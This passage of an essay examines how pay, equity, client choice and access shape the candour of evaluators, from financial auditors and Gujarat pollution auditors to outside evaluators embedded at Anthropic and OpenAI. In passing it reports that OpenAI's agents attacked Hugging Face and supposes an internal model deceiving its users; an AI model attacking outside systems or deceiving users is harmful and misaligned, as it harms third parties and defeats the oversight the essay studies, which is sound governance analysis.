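One reply to Greenblatt was that a company should decide in advance how it will respond to each level of risk, so that its response doesn't depend on how loyal the evaluator seems or how much money she has lost. Greenblatt agreed that this was the ideal but didn't expect companies to reach it. He still concluded that they should pay risk evaluators in cash. He thought the case for equity would be good if all evaluators were incorruptible altruists, but didn't think companies could rely on that.

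Another participant suggested paying evaluators nothing until events proved them right, then giving them a large prize. This would exclude competent people without other income. It would also reward evaluators for warnings that came true but do little for those who correctly found a system safe.

#### Carlsmith's decision to accept equity

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who moved from the grantmaker Open Philanthropy to Anthropic in late 2025, explained publicly why he would accept the company's equity for the time being. He agreed that the conflict of interest was real, because equity could bias how employees assess evidence. It could also give employees who assessed the evidence correctly a reason to put shareholders' interests ahead of the world's.

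He weighed these drawbacks against the good he could do by donating the money and against the benefits to his own life, such as helping his family, having more career freedom and paying for his own projects. He planned to keep reviewing the decision with colleagues and friends, and to give up the equity if his role or his view of the drawbacks changed.

This plan relies on his judgment to recognise a harmful conflict, but the conflict may affect that judgment. The advisers in the company-valuation experiment greatly underestimated how much their role had influenced them. Friends outside Anthropic could provide a partial check, as long as they own no shares themselves.

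Carlsmith also noted that refusing equity wouldn't make him neutral, since an employee may stay quiet to protect a cash salary. He distinguished paying safety staff the same amount in cash from expecting them to accept less. Informal pressure to refuse equity would amount to a large pay cut, which could drive researchers who care about both safety and money into jobs that make models more capable.

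Even an equal amount of cash may look like a pay cut when share prices rise. Anthropic's shares closed about 17% above the offering price on their first day. A colleague with $2 million in shares at the offering price would have gained about $340,000 that day, while an evaluator with $2 million in cash would have gained nothing. The evaluator would have ended up ahead of the colleague if the price had fallen, but people who join a fast-growing company seldom expect that.

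#### Coxon's remaining stake

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, after four months there and two months before any of his equity would have vested. He warned publicly that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and told Mills that he no longer had anything to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". Giving up the equity makes his warning a costly signal, although he had less to lose than a researcher with years of unvested shares.

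Coxon still owned equity in OpenAI, his previous employer. If he had criticised only Anthropic, this would have been a conflict of interest, because his OpenAI shares might have gained from the damage to a competitor. But his warning concerned the whole industry, and he said he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise on safety to outlast its competitors. If governments had responded by restricting AI development, his shares would probably have lost value. Researchers often move between AI companies, so an evaluator who owns no equity in the company she is judging may still own a large stake in its rival.

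## Who chooses and pays the auditor

A financial auditor checks whether a company's accounts follow the accounting rules. US rules generally bar auditors from owning shares in the companies they audit, so they don't lose money if a critical report lowers the share price. But the company pays the auditor's fee and can hire another firm next year. The investors and banks that rely on the report have little say in who writes it.

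### What a client is worth to its auditor

*Auditor size and audit quality* (DeAngelo, 1981) gave the standard economic account of this problem. Learning a company's books is expensive for a new auditor. The existing auditor has already done it, so it can charge more than its costs without a rival undercutting it. It loses this extra profit if the client leaves.

Suppose it costs $1 million to learn a client's books and $900,000 to do each yearly audit. Over ten years, a new firm would have to charge $1 million a year to break even. The existing auditor can charge the same and keep $100,000 a year, or $1 million over the decade. If the client threatens to leave over a critical report, the auditor could lose that $1 million.

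An auditor that gives in may also lose other clients if they learn that it approved false accounts. Suppose each of those clients is worth $1 million, the chance of discovery is 10%, and half of them would leave after a discovery.

| Other clients | Expected loss from approving false accounts | Loss from refusing |
|---|---|---|
| **2** | $100,000 | $1 million |
| **20** | $1 million | $1 million |
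| **200** | $10 million | $1 million |

With these numbers, a firm gains by giving in only if it has fewer than 20 other clients. DeAngelo concluded that large audit firms should be more independent, since they risk more business by cheating.

The partner who signs the report may have a different incentive from her firm. Suppose she has one client, which brings her a bonus of $50,000 a year, so losing it would cost her $500,000 over ten years. If approving the client's misstated accounts carries a 10% chance of discovery, and discovery would end a career worth $3 million to her, approval costs her $300,000 on average. She gains by approving them, although her firm, with its 200 other clients, loses far more than it saves.

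The people in charge of Arthur Andersen's Enron audit were swayed despite the danger to the firm's reputation. Andersen was one of the five largest accounting firms, so by DeAngelo's argument it should have been hard to sway.

### Stricter with large clients

The best evidence against a simple link between fees and leniency comes from a draft paper that Francis (2000), an accounting professor, sent to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). He and J. Kenneth Reynolds examined local offices because partners win clients and sign reports there. The largest client of each of the five biggest firms accounted for less than 0.2% of all the sales the firm audited, while the average client accounted for about 8% of the sales its local office audited.

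A *going-concern opinion* is an unwelcome report in which an auditor warns of substantial doubt that a company can survive another year. A study of these opinions covered 2,439 American companies that had made a loss or run short of cash from their operations in 1996. Auditors gave 224 of them a warning.

Audit offices gave their most valuable clients more warnings than they gave other clients in similar financial trouble, the opposite of what we would expect if the offices were protecting them. In a wider sample, large clients also had less freedom to use accounting estimates that can make profits look better.

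Francis and Reynolds attribute this strictness to fear of lawsuits and lost reputation. A claim for 10% of the market value of a company like General Motors would have exceeded the yearly worldwide revenue of any of the five firms. Francis, Mehta and Zhao (2015) cite later work that also found auditors were stricter with clients that were large relative to the auditor's office. Larger offices were more likely to issue going-concern opinions, which is consistent with DeAngelo's argument.

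The 2000 paper assumes that auditors report objectively on their small clients. If auditors were equally lenient with all clients, comparing large clients with small ones wouldn't reveal it. The paper also estimates a client's importance from its sales, so a client that bought millions of dollars of consulting looks no more valuable than one with equal sales that bought only an audit.

It is also unusually easy for auditors to be candid in going-concern opinions. If a large company fails a few months after a clean report, the failure is widely noticed and the investors sue. But an auditor who accepts a doubtful way of booking profits may go years before anyone objects, and can then argue that the rules were unclear.

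### The American rules after Enron

In 2002, the U.S. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act (*Public Law 107–204*), which changed several parts of the relationship between listed companies and their auditors.

| Rule | Pressure it reduces | Pressure it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| **The board's audit committee appoints, pays and oversees the auditor** | Executives can't simply replace an auditor who questions their accounts | The company still pays, and its own directors still choose |
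| **The lead partner and the reviewing partner must leave a client after five years** | Each partner has less future income, and less of a friendship, to protect | The firm can keep the client indefinitely |
| **The auditor may not sell the client bookkeeping, legal advice and certain other services** | The client can't reward leniency with these contracts | The committee can still approve other services, such as tax advice |
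| **A firm may not audit a company whose chief executive or top finance officer worked on its audit within the past year** | Auditors have less reason to please a future employer, and face fewer former colleagues | A job at the client is still possible after the wait |

Members of the audit committee cannot take consulting fees from the company or hold an executive post there. If an auditor finds that the finance chief overstated profits, they therefore have less reason than the finance chief to resent it. But they may still dislike a finding that makes the whole board look careless.

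The five-year limit would change the partner's decision in the example. At the start of her term, she could lose at most $250,000 in bonuses by refusing to approve false accounts, which is less than the $300,000 that approving them would cost her on average. In her final year she could lose only $50,000, so she would have little left to protect, like Washington's retiring judges. The limit works only if her firm doesn't punish her for losing the client.

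The SEC put the Act into effect through the rules in *Strengthening the Commission's Requirements Regarding Auditor Independence*. Under these rules, a firm also doesn't count as independent if an audit partner earns money for selling a client other services. The rules can make the waiting period much longer than a year. In one SEC example, an auditor who last worked on a company's audit in March 2003 can't take a senior financial post there before March 2005 unless the company changes auditors.

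#### Why firms don't have to rotate

The U.S. Congress required audit partners to rotate. Three former SEC chairmen had supported compulsory rotation of audit firms, but Congress instead ordered a study of its likely effects.

The main objection to changing auditors regularly is the cost of learning each client's books. If each change costs $1 million, as in the example, a change every ten years would add an average of $100,000 a year to the cost of auditing a company, and a change every five years would add $200,000. A new auditor may also miss a problem that an experienced one would recognise. But a new firm has no past approvals of its own to defend.

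Rotation also leaves the auditor dependent on the client if the client can dismiss it early. A firm in the second year of a ten-year limit could still lose eight years of profit. Moore and colleagues proposed a fixed term without dismissal, which would remove that threat, but the firm might still hope to sell the client other services later.

#### A central fund for the inspectors

The Act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects audit firms, and gave it a source of money that no single company controls. Listed companies pay a yearly fee in proportion to their market value, whatever the inspectors think of their auditors. Money from the board's fines goes to scholarships for accounting students, so the board can't increase its own budget by imposing more fines. The board still depends on the SEC, which must approve that budget.

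Congress made the inspectors' income independent of the companies' approval but let clients keep paying their auditors. Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

The SEC is reviewing its auditor independence rules. In July 2026, its chief accountant, Kurt Hohl, described a gradual process with no proposal for new rules before 2027, according to the Center for Audit Quality's *Conversation with SEC Leaders* (2026). He denies that the aim is to relax the rules, Ho reports in *SEC Chief Accountant Hohl Dispels Rumors of Weakening Auditor Independence Rules*. One reason for the review is that private equity investors are buying stakes in accounting firms and might also own companies that those firms audit.

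### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996, highly polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to submit yearly audits. Each factory hires a private firm, which visits three times a year, measures the pollution and reports to the state regulator. The system already had safeguards. A firm could audit the same factory for no more than three years in a row, its teams had to renew their certificates every two years, and the regulator could disqualify it for false reports.

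The safeguards didn't work well. Among plants that reported a price, the average was about 24,000 rupees ($480), but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind, cost about 40,000 rupees. At the lower price, some auditors were probably inventing readings.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system. Their sample was 473 plants in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly put about half of these under new rules for the audits of 2009 and 2010:

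- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, whatever the report said. The researchers had raised this money, so the plants didn't pay for their audits.
- Staff from engineering colleges repeated 20% of the readings without warning, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeated ones. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

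#### False reports

Towards the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at plants under the old rules, where auditors weren't expecting it. Auditors there had reported that 7% of boiler chimneys exceeded the legal limit for soot and dust, but the colleges found that 59% did. Auditors had put 73% of their readings just below the limit, at 75% to 100% of it, compared with only 19% of the colleges' readings.

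Across all pollutants, auditors under the old rules falsely reported about 29% of readings as legal. The new rules cut this by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some false reporting continued, and suspiciously many readings still fell just below the limit.

Many firms worked under both systems at once (15 of the 34 in the second year). These firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a legal reading at a plant under the new rules than at one under the old rules, so the improvement can't simply be due to more honest firms joining the new scheme. Duflo and colleagues also compared these firms' readings with the colleges' readings. The result pointed the same way, but the sample was too small to be conclusive.

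#### Pollution

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at all the plants they could. Plants under the new rules polluted 0.21 standard deviations less than the others (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Nearly all of the clear improvement was in water pollution.

The dirtiest plants made most of the cuts in pollution, and the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. The regulator's penalties explain this pattern, because an honest report posed little risk to plants slightly over the limit. The regulator threatened to close a plant or cut off its electricity in over 70% of cases where pollution was more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

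The size of the effect depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants under the old rules. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the estimated reduction fell to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. They tentatively estimated the reform's costs at $1,300 per plant and its benefits at $7,300. The funder 3ie later reported that Gujarat's regulator was changing its rules to make audits independent.

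#### What made the difference

The experiment changed who chose the auditor, who paid, how much, and who checked the work, so it can't show how much each change contributed. The sample was too small to test them separately. Duflo and colleagues also argue that the parts depend on each other. A higher fee without checks might only have given auditors more money for the same invented readings. Checks without random assignment would have left audit firms competing for clients who wanted a lenient auditor. And if the fee didn't cover the cost of taking readings, even an honest auditor couldn't do the work properly.

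There is some evidence on individual parts of the new rules. Reported pollution rose sharply when the accuracy bonus began, although other things could have changed at the same time. Audit firms whose work had recently been checked also reported more accurately at plants under the old rules, perhaps because they realised that someone might check those reports too.

The Gujarat auditors were not secure. They no longer had to fear the plant, but they could now lose pay for false readings and might lose their place in the scheme. The higher fee may have worked by giving them more to lose if the regulator disqualified them. In the model *V* > *p* × *L*, the loss follows an unwelcome report, but the new threat in Gujarat followed a false one, so it encouraged candour. A guaranteed income with no checks would have removed this threat as well as the plant's.

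Part of the improvement may also have come from auditors putting in more effort. The larger fee paid for taking a sample, and an auditor who never took one had no honest judgment to withhold. The experiment therefore measured accuracy more directly than candour.

The results also bear on the claim that auditors cannot be impartial while clients employ them, because of bias they don't notice. Much of the false reporting changed quickly in response to money and checks, which suggests that it was deliberate. But these auditors spent only about three days a year at each plant. A financial auditor who works with the same executives for months has more opportunity to adopt their point of view.

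Gujarat also shows a limit of DeAngelo's argument. A reputation for leniency hurts an auditor only if clients lose something by hiring it. The plants mainly needed a report that would satisfy the regulator, and the regulator rarely examined the reports closely because it didn't trust them, so a reputation for leniency could attract clients.

### Credit ratings

Credit rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. Many earn their fees from the borrowers they rate. A borrower can choose whichever agency seems likely to rate its next bond highest.

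Duflo and colleagues summarise two studies of this arrangement. Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies by an agency that issuers pay and one that investors pay. The ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake. Griffin and Tang studied one agency's ratings of complex bundles of debt. The team that monitored existing ratings was more accurate than the team closer to the agency's business side, and the gap between the two teams' judgments predicted later downgrades.

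In 2008 New York's attorney general reached an agreement with the credit rating agencies under which issuers had to pay upfront. An issuer could no longer refuse to pay after seeing a disappointing rating, but it could still choose a different agency next time.

### Changing the payer or protecting the individual

The Gujarat experiment is the strongest reason to start with who selects and pays the auditor. It did not protect individual inspectors from the audit firms that employed them, which could presumably still dismiss them. Reports improved because the audit firms no longer gained by pleasing the plants. No comparable experiment has protected individual auditors while still letting the client hire the audit firm.

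Protecting only the individual auditor's job would probably achieve less. If an audit firm promised never to dismiss a partner for a critical report, the client could still hire another firm, and the partner's colleagues would still want her to keep the client happy. If she refused, the firm could move her to a smaller client without breaking its promise. The advisers in the company-valuation experiment favoured their clients even when their own fee was fixed.

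Protecting individual auditors becomes useful when their interests differ from their firm's, as with the partner who put $500,000 in bonuses ahead of her firm's reputation. Rotation, and pay that doesn't depend on keeping one client, would address that problem. A promise not to dismiss her would not help, because she feared losing the bonuses rather than her job.

Changing the payer is harder to copy in financial auditing, because someone has to judge the auditors' work. An engineering college can measure the same chimney ten days later, but two competent accountants may disagree for good reasons about what a long-term contract is worth. A bonus for matching a second accountant's answer could therefore teach auditors to guess that answer, like Prendergast's yes-men. Random assignment for a single year would also waste much of the work of learning a company's books, and Duflo and colleagues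 suggest longer assignments in such cases.

An evaluator that worked for five leading AI companies would have only four other clients to lose by going easy on one of them, far fewer than the 20 at which refusing became profitable in DeAngelo's example. Those four might not leave anyway, since a company that wants a quick release may prefer a lenient evaluator. As long as AI companies choose their own evaluators, we can't rely on having many clients to keep an evaluator independent.

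## Outside evaluators of AI companies: payment, access and the right to publish

A financial auditor who angers a client mainly loses future fees, but an organisation that evaluates AI companies can also lose future access to the models and permission to publish the evidence.

### Who pays the evaluators

METR runs on donations and has never accepted funding from AI companies, so offending one couldn't bankrupt it. Its supporters include foundations and the UK AI Security Institute, and it earns a little from a contract with the European AI Office. In August 2026 it announced commitments of about $71 million, raised in six months, according to METR's *Updates*.

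METR also refuses donations from employees of the leading AI companies, which rules out a large source of money. At the offering price, two average Anthropic employees together held about $88 million in equity, more than METR raised in those six months. If METR relied on such donors, a report that lowered Anthropic's share price would also reduce METR's future income.

METR accepts free tokens, the units in which AI companies measure and sell the use of their models. It uses them for research and engineering as well as evaluations. If a company withdrew the tokens, METR could buy access to its released models, but only the company can provide access to unreleased ones.

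Apollo Research thinks evaluators should charge for their work, and it generally asks clients to pay a fair market price, as they would in an established industry (*Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest*, 2025). It rejects work if payment depends on the outcome. It takes no separate grants or investments from organisations it evaluates, and it keeps staff with a financial interest in a company off that company's evaluation.

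These rules prevent a company from offering a bonus for a clean report, but the company can still hire someone else next time. Suppose a contract pays an evaluator $1 million a year whatever the findings, and a harsh report cuts the chance of renewal from 90% to 60%. The report then costs the evaluator $300,000 in expected revenue in the following year alone.

Anthropic chose a commercial evaluator, Accenture's specialist AI business Faculty, to test its models and safeguards from inside Anthropic. Accenture is a large consulting firm. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) reports that both companies expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) reports that Anthropic pays Accenture but considers pooled or government funding better.

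Accenture is big enough to survive the loss of one evaluation contract. But it also helps businesses and governments adopt AI, so it may want good relations with AI companies for reasons unrelated to evaluation fees.

### When the money is safe but the access isn't

Suppose an evaluator funded entirely by donors reviews one company's models four times a year. She thinks a blunt report has a 20% chance of losing her access for two years, or eight reviews, so on average she would lose 1.6 future reviews by being blunt. If she believes each review makes the public safer, she may soften this report to keep doing the others. A larger donation would not change this motive, which she shares with the adviser in Morris's model, who shades her advice now to keep her influence later.

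Gyges (2026) objects in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside some banks. The comparison fails here because a bank can't send its supervisor away.

METR's record suggests that an evaluator in this position can still be critical. In May 2026 METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's report did not adequately support the company's claim that its models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. Five months later Anthropic gave METR much deeper access. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) then agreed that the catastrophic risk from that summer's models had been low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's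 early warning threshold.

METR's case is a weak test of the worry, though, because METR is unusually secure. It has its own money and a public reputation, and Amodei had named it as an example of the evaluators companies should let in. Dropping it after a critical report would have embarrassed Anthropic. A new, little-known evaluator would have less of this protection. Outsiders also cannot tell whether METR would have been more critical if its access had been guaranteed.

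### From promises to contracts

Outside testing of AI models began before companies embedded evaluators. OpenAI has supported independent tests of early model versions since GPT-4, in 2023. The evaluators usually saw what a company chose to send them. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, several companies shared their most capable internal models and a wide range of private information, then approved which of it METR could disclose.

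In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing "employee-like access". They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trained its models. Sam Altman made a similar promise for OpenAI on 12 September, after details of how OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face alarmed the field. Amodei wanted evaluators to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI agreed they should have "editorial independence", according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026).

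#### The dispute over publication

In private negotiations, however, both companies at first sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, two people familiar with the talks told Reuters. Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, adds that the companies did so until at least 5 October, and that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved on by 8 October. The sources were anonymous, and people on one side of a negotiation may describe the other side's opening position as its firm demand.

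Anthropic replied that the account didn't fit all of its work. It said that evaluators it already knew chose their own methods and decided what to publish, but that it kept a right to review and approve reports by new firms while they learned how its models worked. OpenAI said that it did not want to approve whole reports, that it usually removed secret details, and that evaluators could reveal when it had made large cuts.

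Anthropic's distinction gives the least freedom to the least established evaluators. A new firm may well make more technical mistakes, which Anthropic's staff could catch in a review. But Anthropic could correct errors without the power to withhold approval, for instance by publishing a reply beside the report.

The companies' main worry was that evaluators working in their offices could carry secrets to a rival. One proposal was for company staff to watch the evaluators at work, and another was to bar evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Both would protect secrets but make oversight somewhat less candid. Employees may say less to an evaluator when a colleague is listening, and by DeAngelo's argument about auditors, an evaluator with only one client has less to lose elsewhere by going easy on that client.

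#### The terms at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six METR researchers received company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic gave up any veto over their reports. It can require redactions only in narrow categories set in advance, such as customers' data, legally privileged material and the design of its models. METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed. These details come from a Ukrainian news report that quotes the announcement, Sizov's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026).

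OpenAI followed on 16 November with four evaluators: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce is a nonprofit research lab, and Goodfire is a company that studies the inner workings of AI models. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest training run of one kind, and has a preliminary agreement with the company to test the systems that monitor OpenAI's models.

OpenAI's evaluators have less freedom than Altman's promise suggested. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that the group's access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four groups seemed free to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). If an employee whom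 OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

That rule weakens one of the main benefits of embedding. An employee with a serious worry is unlikely to raise it if OpenAI will know about the conversation beforehand. This is especially so after the company dismissed two researchers in October, who say they were fired over their contacts with outside safety groups. OpenAI told NPR that evaluators could ask to speak to more people and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time.

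| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Payment** | METR takes no money from AI companies | Apollo generally asks for market rates | None; OpenAI covers computing and equipment |
| **Length** | Anthropic promised ongoing access | Four months | Six weeks, with a larger assessment planned for early 2027 |
| **Redaction** | Only in categories set in advance | OpenAI may request cuts of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI may request cuts of any non-public information |
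| **Further limits on publishing** | No company veto | Statements by employees need OpenAI's confirmation or independent proof | No results about models used only inside OpenAI |
| **What the evaluator may reveal** | Whether it thinks a redaction was justified | How redactions and refused confirmations affect its conclusions | What access it requested, what OpenAI refused, and how this affected its conclusions |

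Because the contracts are short, OpenAI can drop an evaluator whose report it dislikes by not arranging another assessment, without a formal dismissal. Transluce's pilot begins in early December and lasts six weeks, so Transluce will probably be writing its report while it negotiates the larger assessment. OpenAI could relieve the pressure this puts on Transluce by signing the second agreement before it reads the first report.

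Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although it will also publish what it learns. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks much like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. A company that can refuse such a sum isn't desperate for OpenAI's approval, but its shareholders might still hope for another offer, which would give them a reason to avoid a quarrel.

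### What redaction does to a report

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best example so far of how publication limits work in practice. METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. It could share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was allowed to disclose this, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It described Anthropic's right to redact as covering any non-public information, not just the narrow categories announced three weeks earlier.

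The redactions did not change METR's judgment, but they made it hard to check. Much of the redacted evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, so another expert might have read it differently. Liam Byrne, the chair of a British parliamentary committee, asked Anthropic about the basis for the redactions. White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, replied that the information was commercially sensitive and could help other AI developers move faster. She declined to give the committee the full report and accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

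A company can influence a report without removing anything from it. Two weeks earlier, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) had come out under older terms, which let Anthropic veto the whole text or redact any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions while it checked their draft. This is reassuring about the draft, but a veto could also affect what reviewers write before they submit one, just as OpenAI's exit agreements kept people quiet even though the company never cancelled anyone's vested equity.

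#### Why the right to mention a refusal matters

Apollo can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may report the refusal.

Suppose 20% of the statements that Apollo wants to publish are damaging to OpenAI and the rest are harmless. Suppose also that OpenAI refuses to confirm 70% of the damaging statements, and 10% of the harmless ones because they contain real secrets. Out of 100 statements, it refuses to confirm 14 damaging and 8 harmless ones. A reader who learns of a refusal should therefore raise their estimate of the chance that the statement was damaging from 20% to 64%.

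Readers may worry when they learn that OpenAI refused to confirm a statement, which gives OpenAI a reason to confirm more. If Apollo had to hide the refusals, readers would not notice that the 14 damaging statements were missing. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) therefore treats the right to explain its limits as an essential part of the agreement. The right works less well when a refusal covers something vague. Readers would learn too little to be worried from a sentence such as "OpenAI declined to confirm one statement about training".

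Transluce's limit on internal models is harder to overcome this way. A company may use a model internally for months before it releases anything similar, and the attack on Hugging Face showed that an agent can cause harm outside the company that runs it. If Transluce finds that such a model deceives its users, the public won't hear about it. Transluce will, however, give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which oversees the company's safety work. The agreement therefore lets Transluce be much more candid with the committee than with the public.

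#### The companies' reasons

Companies have good reasons to restrict some of what evaluators publish. A report could help attackers, and details of computing power or training methods would help competitors, some of whom may be less careful. Customers also expect an AI company to keep their data private, and even the evaluators campaigning for more access accept an exception for this data.

Evaluators can also be attacked. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and in the other, attackers systematically probed METR's systems. METR believes no sensitive information was reached, but an evaluator that holds secrets from several AI companies is an attractive target.

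The same fact can be both a trade secret and the best evidence of danger. If a new training method doubles the speed at which models improve, a rival would want the method, and the public has an interest in knowing why progress sped up suddenly. A person familiar with past evaluations told Reuters that this overlap leads to arguments and redactions. Under current terms, the company usually decides first what counts as secret. A neutral reader with access to the full text, such as a government official with a security clearance, could settle disputes without exposing the secret.

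### The Evaluator Forum's conditions

On 18 September 2026, while the companies were still negotiating, more than 100 people signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The signatories included the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and staff of several evaluation groups. They set out five conditions:

- **Independence.** AI companies should not own or govern their evaluators or do other significant business with them. No payment may depend on the findings, and the evaluator has full editorial control.
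- **Several evaluators.** Different organisations should examine different risks and be free to say where they disagree with one another or with company staff.
- **Transparency.** Evaluators should be able to publish their findings and evidence and speak directly to the company's board. Redaction should be limited in time and restricted to purposes such as security, privacy and intellectual property.
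- **Protection from reprisal.** Companies should not punish evaluators for choosing reasonable methods or reaching unflattering conclusions.
- **Access.** Evaluators should see what a senior employee doing the same risk assessment would see, and be able to talk to staff one to one.

The condition on reprisals includes some defence against lawsuits meant to punish evaluators, and funding they can count on even after an unflattering report. A fee that the company agrees to in advance and can't withhold would protect the current report, but an evaluator that the company never hires again would need funding that continues after the relationship ends.

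The condition covers loss of access only in its general wording, although this is the reprisal that a donor-funded evaluator has most reason to fear. The word "reasonable" rightly excludes careless tests from protection, but it also leaves room for dispute, because a company that dislikes a finding can often criticise the method behind it. Many of the letter's signatories would benefit from guaranteed access and funding, so they are partly arguing for their own interests.

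The agreements announced since then meet some of these conditions. Transluce has editorial control, accepts no payment and can take a dispute to the board committee. But it has far less access than a senior employee, and the terms it announced set no time limit on the ban on publishing results about internal models. METR's access at Anthropic is closer to a senior employee's, but the heavy redactions in METR's November report show how much a company can remove solely to protect intellectual property.

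The signatories cite AEF-1, an existing standard, as an example of how to turn such conditions into fixed terms. METR, Transluce and the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio were among its early adopters, and Transluce will use it to document the conditions of its work at OpenAI. A common standard lets readers compare evaluations and spares small evaluators from negotiating every clause alone. Companies can refuse AEF-1, however, and the signatories want such terms codified and enforced.

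### Changing who pays

*Frontier AI Auditing*, by Brundage and colleagues, proposes limits on the equity auditors may hold in the companies they examine. The idea is widely accepted. Anthropic also thinks that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate, and OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes rules on disclosing conflicts and cooling-off periods. An equity limit removes the evaluator's stake in the share price, the *d* × *E* of the earlier model, but not its financial interest in winning the next contract.

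Kalkar and colleagues go further and propose a central fund with assigned evaluators, so that a company neither chooses nor pays the people who test it. A similar arrangement made pollution audits in Gujarat more truthful. How much the fund protected evaluators would depend on its design.

Suppose four companies each pay $10 million a year for an evaluator of their own. An evaluator that angers the company paying it can lose its whole income. If the companies instead pay into a fund that is split equally among the four evaluators, and the angered company withdraws, that evaluator loses only $2.5 million. But the other three also lose $2.5 million each, and they may press the first to be more tactful. Compulsory contributions, like the fees that pay for the inspection of American audit firms, would remove this problem.

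| How the evaluator gets paid | Loss to the critical evaluator | Loss to each of the others |
|---|---|---|
| **By the company it examines** | $10 million | $0 |
| **From a voluntary fund** | $2.5 million | $2.5 million |
| **From a compulsory fund** | $0 | $0 |

Assigning evaluators is difficult because few people can evaluate the most advanced AI models, and many of them have worked for the companies or hope to. A fund that assigned evaluators at random might send a biosecurity specialist to study deception. It could instead choose at random among groups with the right expertise, if there were enough of them. The fund also couldn't make a company open its systems to the assigned evaluator without a law, or a contract that the company couldn't easily leave.

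### What the new rules require

In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed in September 2026, leading AI companies pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. Reuters reported in December that six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month. The accord is voluntary, so an evaluator that lost a contract after a critical report would have no claim under it. The deadline may also give the companies more bargaining power, because a company in a hurry can choose whoever accepts its terms first.

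A 2025 draft of California's SB 813 would have let the state's attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models, and revoke the designation of any body that lost its independence from the industry. Revoking a designation would have punished an evaluator for giving in to pressure, but it wouldn't have stopped companies from applying it.

The individual evaluator is more exposed than her organisation. Her employer, such as METR or Apollo, may dismiss her if her manner endangers a valuable relationship, and the money that keeps her employer independent doesn't guarantee her own job. The company she examines may also be able to exclude her by name. OpenAI must approve each member of Transluce's team and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Some screening is necessary, since these people will see unreleased models. But if OpenAI rejected an outspoken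 researcher, citing confidentiality, she would find it as hard as the employees dismissed in October to show that her candour was the real reason. Her employer could help by promising not to reassign her because a company had complained about her findings, and by publishing how many of its staff each company has turned away.

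## Removal of board members and public officials

The rules of an office determine who can remove the director, trustee or senior official who holds it. *Security of office* means that the holder serves a fixed term, that removing her early requires showing one of a few listed causes, such as neglect of duty, and that the people she oversees have no say in the decision. The list gives a director little protection if the chief executive she oversees can judge whether she has neglected her duty.

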